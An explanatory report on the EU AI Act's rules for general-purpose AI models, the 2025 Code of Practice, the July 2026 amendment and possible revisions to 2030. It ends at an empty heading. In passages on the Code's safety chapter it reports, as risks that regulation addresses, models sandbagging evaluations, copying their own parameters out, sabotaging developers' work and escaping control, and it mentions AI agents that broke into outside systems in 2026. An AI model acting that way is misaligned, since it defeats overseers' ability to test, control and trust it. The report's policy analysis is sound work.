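# How the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI may change through 2030

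## What EU law requires of general-purpose AI today

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which companies can build into many products. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to investigate and fine the makers of such models. Governments, companies and campaigners disagree about what should happen to these rules in the rest of the decade, and much of their disagreement depends on details of the current text.

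### Who makes EU law

Three institutions make most EU law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes it. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 member states, can amend the proposal and must agree on the same text before it becomes law. They usually settle their differences in closed negotiations that include the Commission.

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is a regulation, the most direct kind of law the EU can pass. A regulation binds companies and authorities across the EU as it stands, whereas a directive sets a goal that each member state has to write into its own law. The act's last article makes it "directly applicable in all Member States". The European Commission proposes changes to the act and also enforces its rules for general-purpose models, through a department called the AI Office.

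### How general-purpose models entered the Act

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 as a law about uses of AI. The proposal sorted AI systems into four levels of risk, and the Commission's *AI Act* page still explains the law that way. Practices that pose an unacceptable risk, such as social scoring, are illegal. High-risk uses, such as sorting job applications or scoring exams, carry heavy duties. For chatbots and similar systems, the main duty is to disclose that they are AI. Most other systems carry no new duties.

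A model that can write a poem, screen a CV and repair software has no single use, so it did not fit easily into this scheme. General-purpose models were absent from the initial draft and were added as generative AI spread rapidly, according to Smuha's *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council*. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, according to European Sources Online's chronology. Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023, and by then its members wanted specific duties for the developers of "foundation models", as large general-purpose models were then called.

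In November 2023, in the last weeks of negotiations, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing such duties. The three governments argued that the law should regulate applications of AI rather than the underlying technology. They proposed what they called mandatory self-regulation, under which developers would follow codes of conduct and publish model cards (short documents on what a model can do and how its developer tested it), with no sanctions at first. They were partly concerned for European developers, above all Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, which were trying to catch up with much larger American companies. Parliament's negotiators would not accept a text without binding rules for the most powerful models.

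The negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023. Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May. The Act contains binding duties, as Parliament had demanded, but most general-purpose models face only a light set. Because of the dispute, the Act states these duties in a few broad sentences and leaves much of the practical detail to the Code of Practice.

### The duties of every provider

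Under the Act, a model becomes a system when someone adds components such as a user interface. ChatGPT is a system, and the GPT models underneath it are general-purpose models. The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, give a rough marker of generality: at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and training on a large amount of data. The duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever it is based. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, notes that the definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

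Article 53 gives every provider four duties, according to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, which includes all changes up to 27 July 2026.

Two of these duties concern documentation. The provider must keep an up-to-date technical file on the model, covering its training, testing and evaluation results, and give the file to the AI Office or a national authority on request. It must also give information to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. A firm that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model has its own legal duties for that tool, and can hardly meet them without knowing the model's capabilities and limitations.

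The other two obligations concern training data. The provider needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law and, in particular, for identifying and respecting reservations of rights. These reservations, established by a 2019 directive, let copyright holders opt out of text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of works on which model training depends. The recitals extend this duty to models trained anywhere in the world, so that no provider gains an advantage in Europe by training under laxer copyright rules abroad. The provider must also publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, using a template from the AI Office. The summary is meant to be broad and could, for example, name the main databases and archives and describe other sources in narrative form. The AI Office monitors whether the policy and summary exist but does not check the training data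 work by work, so copyright holders who suspect an infringement still have to pursue it themselves.

A provider from outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU. The representative keeps the technical documentation available for ten years after the model reaches the market, answers to the AI Office, and must resign and inform the Office if it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act. The recitals soften the duties for small companies and for anyone who modifies an existing model. For example, a company that fine-tunes a model (trains it a little further for some purpose) has to document only the modification.

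Providers of open-source models do not have to keep the technical file, inform downstream companies or appoint a representative. This exception applies only if the licence lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider has published its parameters and information on its architecture and use. These providers still need the copyright policy and the training summary, because a model's parameters reveal little about the data used to train it. According to the recitals, a provider loses the exception if it charges for the model or for services tied to it, such as technical support, but placing a model on an open repository does not in itself count as making money from it. The exception does not apply to models with systemic risk.

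### Models with systemic risk

The upper tier consists of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from models with an equivalent impact. Under the legal definition in Article 3, the risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that others build on it.

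The Act classes a model as a systemic-risk model because of its high-impact capabilities, and it defines systemic risk as the risk specific to those capabilities. This is not circular, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with other models, as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The definition therefore depends on a model's rank and only indirectly on its danger. A model that led the field in 2024 can be well behind by 2026 and still be just as able to help an attacker.

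Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model can enter the systemic-risk tier in two ways. First, technical evaluation may show that it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes when training took more than 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations). Second, the Commission may designate a model whose capabilities or impact it considers equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. A provider whose model meets the first condition must notify the Commission within two weeks, and can try to show that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk.

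Article 55 then adds four duties to those in Article 53. The current wording, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces from the official consolidated text, is the same as in 2024; the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment of July 2026, left it alone. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model behave dangerously;
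- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may stem from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it;
- track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with an adequate level of cybersecurity, which the recitals relate to leaks, unauthorised releases and theft.

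Article 55 does not specify how many tests are enough, which risks come first, or when a risk is too high. The "adequate" level of security it requires can be interpreted in many ways.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* supplies these missing details. Thirteen independent experts wrote it over four drafts, with contributions from nearly 1,000 participants, and the Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025. Its Transparency and Copyright chapters detail the obligations in Article 53 and are meant for all providers. The Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) details those in Article 55 and is meant only for the few companies with systemic-risk models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called this chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers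 to test and secure their models.

A provider may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard, a technical norm from the European standards bodies, is available. Only a harmonised standard, not the Code, creates a presumption of conformity, meaning that an authority must treat a company that follows the standard as complying with the law unless the authority can show otherwise. A company that does not sign the Code has the same duties as one that does, but must show the Commission by other adequate means that it fulfils them.

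The drafters changed the text considerably between versions, which Torchio and Goodger (2025) compared in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a brief for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank. The second draft separated "systemic risks", such as nuclear risks and loss of oversight, from "additional risks for consideration", which included risks to fundamental rights. Critics objected that this made concerns such as large-scale discrimination optional. The final version dropped the two-part list and protection for whistleblowers, but kept external assessment of models and some public reporting. Torchio and Goodger found the copyright wording too narrow because its main measures cover web crawling but not other sources of training data, such as what users post on a company's own platform.

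Four risks nevertheless have a special place in the final text, since every signatory must assess them for every systemic-risk model:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for example a model that helps a person with little training to make a weapon;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, where a model makes attacks on computer systems easier or larger;
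- harmful manipulation, where a model influences people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale or in high-stakes settings.

When enforcement began in August 2026, the Commission named these four along with threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Code requires a provider to consider threats to fundamental rights but allows it to conclude that they are not systemic for its model. This gives the provider considerable discretion over the kind of harm that rights organisations care about most.

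### From identifying a risk to releasing a model

Under the Safety and Security chapter, a provider first writes a framework, before any particular model is ready. This standing document sets out how the provider will test its models, what level of risk it will accept, what protections it will apply and who is responsible. Several companies already had similar policies. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within about a year. A 2025 post on the AI Futures blog, run by the group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, noted that these policies were voluntary, that each company enforced its own, and that none then in force covered all four of the risks in the Code.

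For each model, the provider first identifies the risks. It starts with the four above and then considers whether others are systemic too. Torchio and Goodger mention major accidents, child sexual abuse material and effects on mental health. For each risk it identifies, the provider writes scenarios describing how the model could lead to the harm.

Next, the provider analyses each risk. It gathers evidence that does not depend on the model, such as past incidents and research literature, and it evaluates the model itself. The evaluations must be at least state of the art and go beyond quiz questions to include open-ended methods. Examples are red-teaming, in which experts attack the model, and human uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a dangerous task with and without the model's help. The evaluations must also cover what the model tends to do as well as what it can do,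 for example whether it deliberately underperforms in tests. The provider then uses all this evidence to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.

Qualified external evaluators must also take part, though Torchio and Goodger note an exception for models "similarly safe" to one that already complies. The AI Futures blog describes the requirement as applying to every frontier model. The amount of outside scrutiny the Code produces will depend on how often providers invoke the exception. Torchio and Goodger expect companies to use it less than one might fear, since a company selling a new model has reason to present it as different from the last.

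The provider then decides whether the risk is acceptable. It compares its estimate with tiers it has defined in advance, mostly by capability, and allows a safety margin. A tier for cyber offence might be the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help. The provider must also forecast, with reasons, when its models will reach the next tier. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a template for such frameworks that follows the same order: identification, analysis, acceptance, then mitigation.

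If the risk is too high, the provider has to reduce it and assess it again. Safety mitigations act on the model's behaviour, for example by filtering the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, or giving access only to vetted users. Security mitigations protect the model from theft. The provider states which attackers it aims to withstand, which must include at least outsiders without state backing and insiders in the company. The security measures also have to address the risk that a model copies its own parameters out of the company or sabotages the company's work. A provider can skip the security part if its model is weaker than one already free to download, because stealing it would give a thief nothing new.

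The provider may go ahead only if it judges the remaining risks acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict the model, withhold it or, if it is already available, withdraw it. Unlike a new drug, a model does not need a regulator's approval before release, and the provider itself decides what level of risk is acceptable. The check on its decision is a Model Report, which contains the evaluation results, the reasons for accepting the risks, the security measures and the document that specifies how the model should behave. The report is due at release, with leeway of up to about three weeks after deployment, according to the AI Futures blog. Torchio and Goodger regard this timing as the chapter's main weakness, because regulators may learn of a dangerous capability only once the public is using it. They want interim reports before release.

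After release, the provider monitors the model and reports serious incidents. The deadline for a first report runs from when the provider learns that the model was involved, and it depends on the harm: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure; five for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or escape of a model's parameters; ten for a death; and fifteen for other serious harm, such as harm to health or fundamental rights. Authorities might not know that a model had played a part even in a highly visible event, such as a regional power cut, and a model that had copied itself to outside servers could go unnoticed by everyone except its provider.

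Much therefore depends on the phrase "state of the art". The AI Futures blog expresses the hope that one company's better practice will become the minimum for the others. That is plausible as long as some company keeps improving. The phrase offers less protection if competitive pressure causes all the leading developers to relax their practices together, since the benchmark would be the practice of the industry the rule is meant to restrain.

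### Who signed

The European Commission lists 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. The European companies Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, on whose behalf France and Germany had resisted binding rules in 2023, also signed.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. In a statement quoted in The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, the company said it supported AI safety but considered the rest of the Code harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions an overreach. xAI remains subject to Article 53 and must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any of the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Chinese developers Alibaba,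 Baidu and DeepSeek are also not on the list of signatories.

Signing the code of practice mostly gives a company a better relationship with the supervisor. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories were expected to face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. A company that refused in 2025 can still sign because there is no closing date, according to a European Commission question-and-answer page.

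### When the duties apply

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains its powers to enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |

Between August 2025 and August 2026, the duties were binding, but the Commission could not yet fine providers of general-purpose models for ignoring them. Under the timetable in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the deadline for older models is still to come. A model that reached the market in July 2025 has until August 2027 to comply, while an equally capable model released a month or two later had to comply fully from its first day.

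## How the rules can be changed before 2030, and how they were changed in 2026

The rules for general-purpose models can change in five main ways before 2030. The Commission can issue guidelines, designate a single model as posing systemic risk, oversee a revision of the Code of Practice, adopt a delegated act, or propose a new law. The first four are fairly quick, but they change only how a duty works in practice or which models it covers. Changing the duties themselves requires a law that both Parliament and the Council accept. The EU has passed one substantive amendment so far, in July 2026, and it did not change the duties on general-purpose models.

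### Guidelines and the designation of single models

Guidelines are the Commission's quickest tool. The Commission uses them to explain how it interprets the Act and intends to apply it, and neither Parliament nor the Council votes on them. In April 2025 it opened a consultation on guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, and it published the guidelines about three months later, in July. Under these guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. This threshold can determine whether a company has any duties under the Act. However, guidelines cannot add duties, and they do not bind the courts, so a company fined on the basis of the Commission's interpretation can ask the EU's judges to interpret the Act differently.

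Designation does not depend on the compute threshold, so it is the natural route for a model that is unusually capable for its size. The Commission decides alone, using criteria in an annex to the Act that include the model's size, benchmark performance and number of users. The Act sets no deadline, so the timing depends on how soon the AI Office or the scientific panel has good evidence about the model. A provider that disagrees can ask for a reassessment, but not until six months after the decision. A designated model is subject to the four duties of Article 55, and the Commission cannot use designation to add more. Each designation covers one model, so a similar model from another company needs its own decision.

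### Revising the Code of Practice

The Code can change more than guidelines can, because it contains the practical detail behind the duties. The AI Office organises the drafting. Work on the first version began in September 2024 and ended in July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline. Revising one chapter could be faster now that the structure exists. A review is due about every two years, so the first is due in mid-2027.

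A revised Code still could not bind a company that refuses to sign it, and it could only spell out duties already in Articles 53 and 55. A much stricter version might well lose signatories, since Meta refused to sign the present Code and xAI accepted only one of its three chapters.

The 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed who judges the Code. Under the 2024 text, the AI Office assessed codes together with the AI Board, which has one representative from each member state. The Commission could also formally approve a code and give it general validity across the EU. The amendment removed that power of approval. The Commission now assesses codes, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and must publish its assessment. A recital of the signed text, the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), explains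 that formal approval was not strictly necessary because codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption of conformity.

The Commission can still set common rules for all model providers if the Code proves inadequate, although the recital alone suggests that it can no longer turn the content of a code into binding rules. The amendment replaced only one paragraph of Article 56 and left the one that grants this power in place. Representatives of the member states would vote on such rules in a committee. The Commission confirmed in August 2025 that the Code was adequate, so it would first have to reverse that judgement. The recital also lists the separate article on codes for marking AI-generated content among those that no longer grant the power, but the amended article still grants a similar one.

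### Delegated acts

With a delegated act, the Commission can rewrite specified parts of the Act. Article 97 lists the provisions that give it this power, and four of them concern general-purpose models. The Commission can:

- adjust the thresholds for the systemic-risk tier, including the figure of 10^25 FLOP, and add benchmarks and indicators;
- update the criteria for designating a single model;
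- specify how providers measure things such as training compute and energy use;
- change the list of information that belongs in the technical documentation.

The list of articles that allow delegated acts does not include Article 55 or Article 101, which covers fines for model providers. The Commission can therefore use a delegated act to decide which models count as having systemic risk, but not to change what their providers must do. For example, it could release a number of models from the presumption of systemic risk by raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, but it could not drop the duty to report serious incidents or require providers to obtain approval before releasing a model.

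Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission consults experts from the member states and normally publishes a draft for comment. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. The process will realistically take at least six months, and could take a year if the act is disputed. Neither institution can amend the text. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to block it, and the Council needs a qualified majority, which is a large majority weighted by population. These voting rules favour the Commission, because the act takes effect unless one of the two institutions has enough votes to block it. However, either institution can revoke the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts at any time.

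### A new law

A new law can change anything in the Act, including Article 55 and the fines. Only the Commission can propose one, though Parliament can ask it to. The European Commission's *Article 112*, which reproduces the Act's article on evaluation and review, requires the Commission to propose amendments "if necessary", taking account of developments in technology and of the effects of AI on health, safety and fundamental rights. The Commission does not have to wait for a scheduled review, and it had not completed any of the large ones when it proposed the 2026 amendment.

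The disadvantage for the Commission is losing control of the text. Parliament and the Council can add subjects the Commission left out and delete parts it wanted, and they did both in 2026.

### The calendar to 2031

The amendment changes Articles 111 and 113 but not Article 112, so the review dates that Parliament and the Council set there in 2024 are unchanged. The table lists them with other dates that affect the rules for general-purpose models. Dates marked "about" are based on periods set in the Act or on normal practice.

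| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| About July 2027 | First two-yearly review of the Code of Practice |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules begin for stand-alone systems |
| 1 January 2028 | The EU's next seven-year budget begins |
| 2 August 2028 | Commission reports on the AI Office, on supervision and on energy use; high-risk rules begin for AI in regulated products |
| About 1 November 2028 | Commission reports on its use of delegated powers |
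| About 1 May 2029 | Last day for Parliament or the Council to oppose their renewal |
| June 2029 | European elections |
| 1 August 2029 | Delegated powers lapse or renew for five years |
| 2 August 2029 | General review of the Act, including the question of an EU agency |
| About December 2029 | A new Commission takes office |
| 2 August 2031 | Assessment of how the Act has been enforced |

The Commission must also make a yearly check, but it covers only the list of high-risk uses and the list of banned practices, not the general-purpose chapter. The reports due in August 2028 address that chapter only indirectly. In one, the Commission must say whether the AI Office has enough powers and whether to upgrade it and give it more resources. In another, it must review progress on standards for developing general-purpose models with less energy, and consider whether binding measures are needed.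 That review could lead to a new duty on energy use for model providers. The general review of August 2029 is the first one scheduled to assess whether Articles 53 and 55 themselves are adequate.

Because the 2026 amendment delayed the high-risk rules but not the review dates, the Commission will have less evidence than Parliament and the Council planned for. In August 2028 it must report on whether to extend the list of high-risk areas. By then the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will have applied for eight months instead of the two years originally planned, and the rules for AI in products will begin to apply on the day the report is due. The Commission should know much more about how well the rules for general-purpose models work, because it will have been able to enforce them for two full years.

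The Commission's evaluation of the AI Office will also come too late to shape the main spending limits in the EU's seven-year budget, unless the Commission finishes it early. Member states and Parliament have to settle those limits before 2028 begins, and the evaluation is not due until seven months into that year. Annual budgets can still shift money afterwards. The amendment added a sentence to Article 64 under which the Office "shall be allocated adequate resources", but this does not override the budgetary procedure. Under a recital, the Office should have enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but recitals are not binding by themselves.

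The Commission's delegated powers, including the power to move the compute threshold, run for five years from 1 August 2024. They renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before they end, which puts the deadline around the start of May 2029. Parliament usually holds its last pre-election session in April, so any objection from Parliament will have to come from the outgoing members. A new Parliament could still revoke the power later. If the power lapsed, only a new law could change the threshold, but the Commission could still designate individual models.

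The general review is due two months after the election and, if 2024 is a guide, about four months before a new Commission takes office. The outgoing Commission will probably write it, and its successor will decide whether to act on it. This timing matters most for whether to create a separate agency. The AI Office is a department of the Commission, under the same political leadership as EU trade and industrial policy, whereas an agency would have its own legal identity, management and budget. Creating one requires a new law and then time to hire staff. The Commission proposed the EU's anti-money-laundering authority in July 2021, and it began work in July 2025. An AI agency proposed in early 2030 and built at the same speed would open in 2034. Article 112 requires the Commission to consider an agency again in 2031, so a decision in 2029 to wait would not be final.

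### How the 2026 amendment became law

The Commission proposed the amendment on 19 November 2025, together with changes to other digital laws, as part of a wider effort to simplify EU legislation. *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), counts ten simplification packages since February 2025, on subjects from farming to defence.

The Council and Parliament both adopted positions within about four months, the Council on 13 March 2026 and Parliament on 26 March, by 569 votes to 45, according to Conventus Law. They already agreed on the central point, postponing the high-risk rules to fixed dates. The meeting on 28 April was supposed to be the second and last, according to IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center*.

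EU countries and lawmakers failed to reach a deal after twelve hours of talks. Foo (2026), in *EU countries, lawmakers fail to reach deal on watered-down AI rules*, reported for Reuters that some governments and members of Parliament insisted on exempting industries that already had their own product-safety laws. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of Parliament, said that "Big Tech is probably popping champagne" while European companies that had prepared for the rules faced chaos.

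The dispute was about two lists of product laws in an annex to the Act. If a law is on the first list, an AI system that serves as a safety component in a product it covers must meet the Act's high-risk requirements as well as the product law. If the law is on the second list, most of the Act does not apply directly, and the product law has to include similar requirements. The European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a table of negotiating positions dated 8 May, shows that Parliament wanted to move every law on the first list to the second, including those on toys, lifts and medical devices, but in the end only the machinery law was moved.

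For the other products, the negotiators agreed that the Commission must adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027. These must identify where a product law already gives equal or better protection, and limit the Act's requirements in those cases. The Commission must also publish guidelines on the overlap between the Act and the product laws by 1 August 2027. This leaves the Commission to settle much of the April dispute, and industry associations will probably continue to press their case there.

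The negotiators emerged from the final round with a deal at 4:39 a.m. on 7 May, according to Table.Media's *AI Omnibus* (2026). The adopted text still labels AI safety components in machinery as high-risk, although *AI Omnibus* reports that AI covered by the machinery law will no longer automatically count as such. The requirements for these components will instead come from the machinery law, which the Commission must update in time for August 2028.

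The member states' ambassadors confirmed the deal on 13 May, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The text appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules were originally due to begin. An EU law normally enters into force twenty days after publication, but the negotiators shortened this to three days as a matter of urgency, since the normal date of 13 August would have fallen after the high-risk rules had begun.

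### What the amendment changed

The main change in 2026 was a delay to the rules for high-risk AI. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, education and credit scoring, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. The official reason was that the technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready.

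The delay may last much longer for some systems. If a high-risk system is on the market before the rules start, its provider has to comply only once the design changes significantly, and can keep selling units of the same type until then. For example, a recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could stay outside the high-risk requirements for as long as its design remains essentially the same. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030.

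Parliament and the Council also amended the Act to ban, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The amendment widened the AI Office's remit over some AI systems and gave companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized some of the reliefs that smaller firms already had. It also replaced the duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a weaker duty to support their learning, without requiring any particular level of understanding.

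The Commission did not get everything it asked for. It wanted the high-risk rules to begin only after it had decided that standards and other support were ready. Stand-alone systems would have had six months from that decision and AI in products twelve, with fixed dates as a backstop, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced Proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation (2025/0359)*. The Commission also wanted to give existing generators of text, images and other content until February 2027 to mark their output as artificial, according to Inside Privacy's *Digital Omnibus Package Series*. It also asked to end the registration of systems in high-risk areas that their providers judge not to be high-risk. The negotiators restored a stricter test for using sensitive personal data to correct bias, according to a digest by the consultancy iason.

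| Subject | The Commission's proposal | The final law |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the high-risk rules | After a Commission decision, and by December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
| Marking by existing content generators | From 2 February 2027 | From 2 December 2026 |
| Registering systems judged not high-risk | No longer required | Still required, with two fewer items of information |
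| Sensitive data for correcting bias | A looser test of necessity | Only where strictly necessary |

The fixed dates are the same as the backstops in the proposal, so the Commission lost the power to start the rules earlier, and companies received the longest delay the Commission had offered. This helps explain why observers described the outcome in opposite ways. Reuters called the new rules "watered-down", meaning that they required less of companies. The law firm Linklaters complained in *Omnibus agreement* that the negotiators had watered down simplifications that were modest to begin with. Both descriptions are fair, because the amendment postponed a great deal but repealed little.

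The 2026 amendment postponed nothing for the makers of general-purpose models. It changes Articles 50 and 56 but not the articles between them, which define the systemic-risk tier and contain all the duties of model providers. Article 101 on fines is also unchanged. *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, also finds that the amendment neither suspends nor defers these duties. The argument for delay did not apply well to model providers, because they already had the Code in place of standards and were supervised by the AI Office rather than by 27 national authorities at different stages of readiness.

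A few changes affect model makers indirectly. When a company supplies a model for someone else's high-risk system, the company and the system's provider must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The amendment allows fines for breaching this duty. Because the duty is in the high-risk chapter, it begins in December 2027 at the earliest.

### How long the next change could take

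The amendment took just over eight months from proposal to entry into force, and the original Act took more than three years.

| Stage | Original Act | 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal | April 2021 | 19 November 2025 |
| Council position | 6 December 2022 | 13 March 2026 |
| Parliament position | 14 June 2023 | 26 March 2026 |
| Political deal | 9 December 2023 | 7 May 2026 |
| Entry into force | 1 August 2024 | 27 July 2026 |
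| Total | About 39 months | About 8 months |

The amendment was faster than the original Act mostly because less time passed before the negotiations. Parliament took four months to settle its position on the amendment, compared with 26 months for the original Act. The formal steps after the deal were also faster. For the original Act, the steps between the deal and entry into force in 2024 took almost eight months, nearly as long as the whole amendment process.

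The 2026 changes passed quickly in large part because of the August deadline. If the negotiators had failed, rules that most of them wanted to postpone would have taken effect without the standards needed to apply them. Nearly everyone stood to lose from further delay, so the breakdown in talks in April lasted only nine days. A proposal for stricter duties on frontier models would not create the same pressure, because the existing duties would continue if talks failed, and opponents could gain by waiting. A proposal to lighten or postpone the duties would move quickly only if a deadline was approaching, and no deadline for general-purpose models remains after August 2027, when older models must comply.

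The next table applies both speeds to possible dates for a proposal.

| Proposal made | In force after 8 months | In force after 39 months |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | September 2027 | April 2030 |
| December 2027 | August 2028 | March 2031 |
| August 2028, with the reports | April 2029 | November 2031 |
| January 2030, after the general review | September 2030 | April 2033 |

New duties usually start some time after the law containing them enters into force. The new bans of 2026 began after about four months. The original duties for new general-purpose models began after a year, and the Commission could not enforce them for another year. If the Commission proposed new duties in January 2030, they would therefore be unlikely to apply before 2031, even at the record speed of 2026.

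A proposal made in 2027 has a better chance, but the 2029 elections limit the time to pass it. Parliament's unfinished business lapses at the end of a term unless the new members choose to resume it, and a new Commission can withdraw its predecessor's proposals. A law proposed in early 2027 would have about two years before Parliament's last session in April 2029, three times as long as the 2026 amendment took but much less than the original Act took. That should be enough for a limited change, such as new powers for the AI Office or one additional duty for systemic-risk models, which could then apply in 2029 or 2030. A proposal accompanying the August 2028 reports would have to pass as quickly as the 2026 amendment did to be finished by April 2029. If the Commission proposes nothing by the end of 2027, Articles 53 and 55 will most likely read the same at the end of 2030 as they do now, and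 any changes to the rules will come through the Code, guidelines, designations and delegated acts.

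## The case for enforcing the present law before changing it

A proposal to change the duties on general-purpose models would take months or years to become law, and its final content would be uncertain. The Commission and several campaigners who often criticise it conclude that the EU should first use the powers it gained on 2 August 2026. The Commission considers the law good enough, while the campaigners worry that a law the Commission never uses will have no authority over the companies it covers.

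### The Commission's position

In October 2026 the Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier called the rules "fully fit for purpose", according to an AFP report, The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

The Commission reads the Act as covering a model throughout its life. A provider must notify the Commission when it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, so supervision can begin before release. The Commission's first formal questions to providers, in late August, also covered how they monitor models already on the market, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. Regnier says the Commission can act against a provider "starting from the testing phase" if the provider loses control of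 a model and this affects the EU's internal market. Four members of Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who was a lead negotiator on the Act, dispute this, pointing out that the Act does not apply to research, testing or development.

The Commission also argues that EU rules anticipated the dangers that caused alarm in 2026, when AI agents broke into outside companies' systems. Loss of control and cyber offence are two of the four risks the Code singles out. In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Michael McNamara, an Irish member who helps lead Parliament's monitoring of AI, replied that the EU had already legislated for exactly that scenario, according to Digi24's *Avertismentele privind riscul ca inteligența artificială să „ne ucidă pe toți”*.

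Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in October that competition between developers had become so fierce that companies might release products without enough testing, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. In her view, the Act exists to keep untested and dangerous systems off the market. She expects countries that now reject regulation to return to it quickly. Regnier has said that companies must prove that people can use their services safely, according to Ekonomist's *AB güvenlik standartlarından taviz vermiyor*. That sounds stricter than the law, which requires no approval before release.

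The Commission relies on guidance and expert advice to keep the rules up to date. Virkkunen said that the newest models were getting harder to evaluate, and that the Commission had therefore sent companies guidance on external evaluation along with its questions. The Code already requires external evaluators in most cases, so the Commission could explain what it expects of them without asking Parliament or the Council. It has also appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and a broader Advisory Forum, both for two-year terms (ERA Portal Austria, *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement*, 2026). In November, the AI Office briefed the Forum on new capabilities, incidents and the use of AI to automate AI research (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

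This position may change. In her annual speech to Parliament on 16 September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen backed calls from the leading American developers for an AI slowdown, and said that the EU's existing rules put Europe in a position to shape global efforts (Reuters, *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks*, 2026). According to Uuk's summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026), the New York Times found later that month that she and her commissioners had yet to decide whether to regulate more heavily, and that they feared economic and geopolitical harm if other countries did not follow.

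### The letter of July 2026

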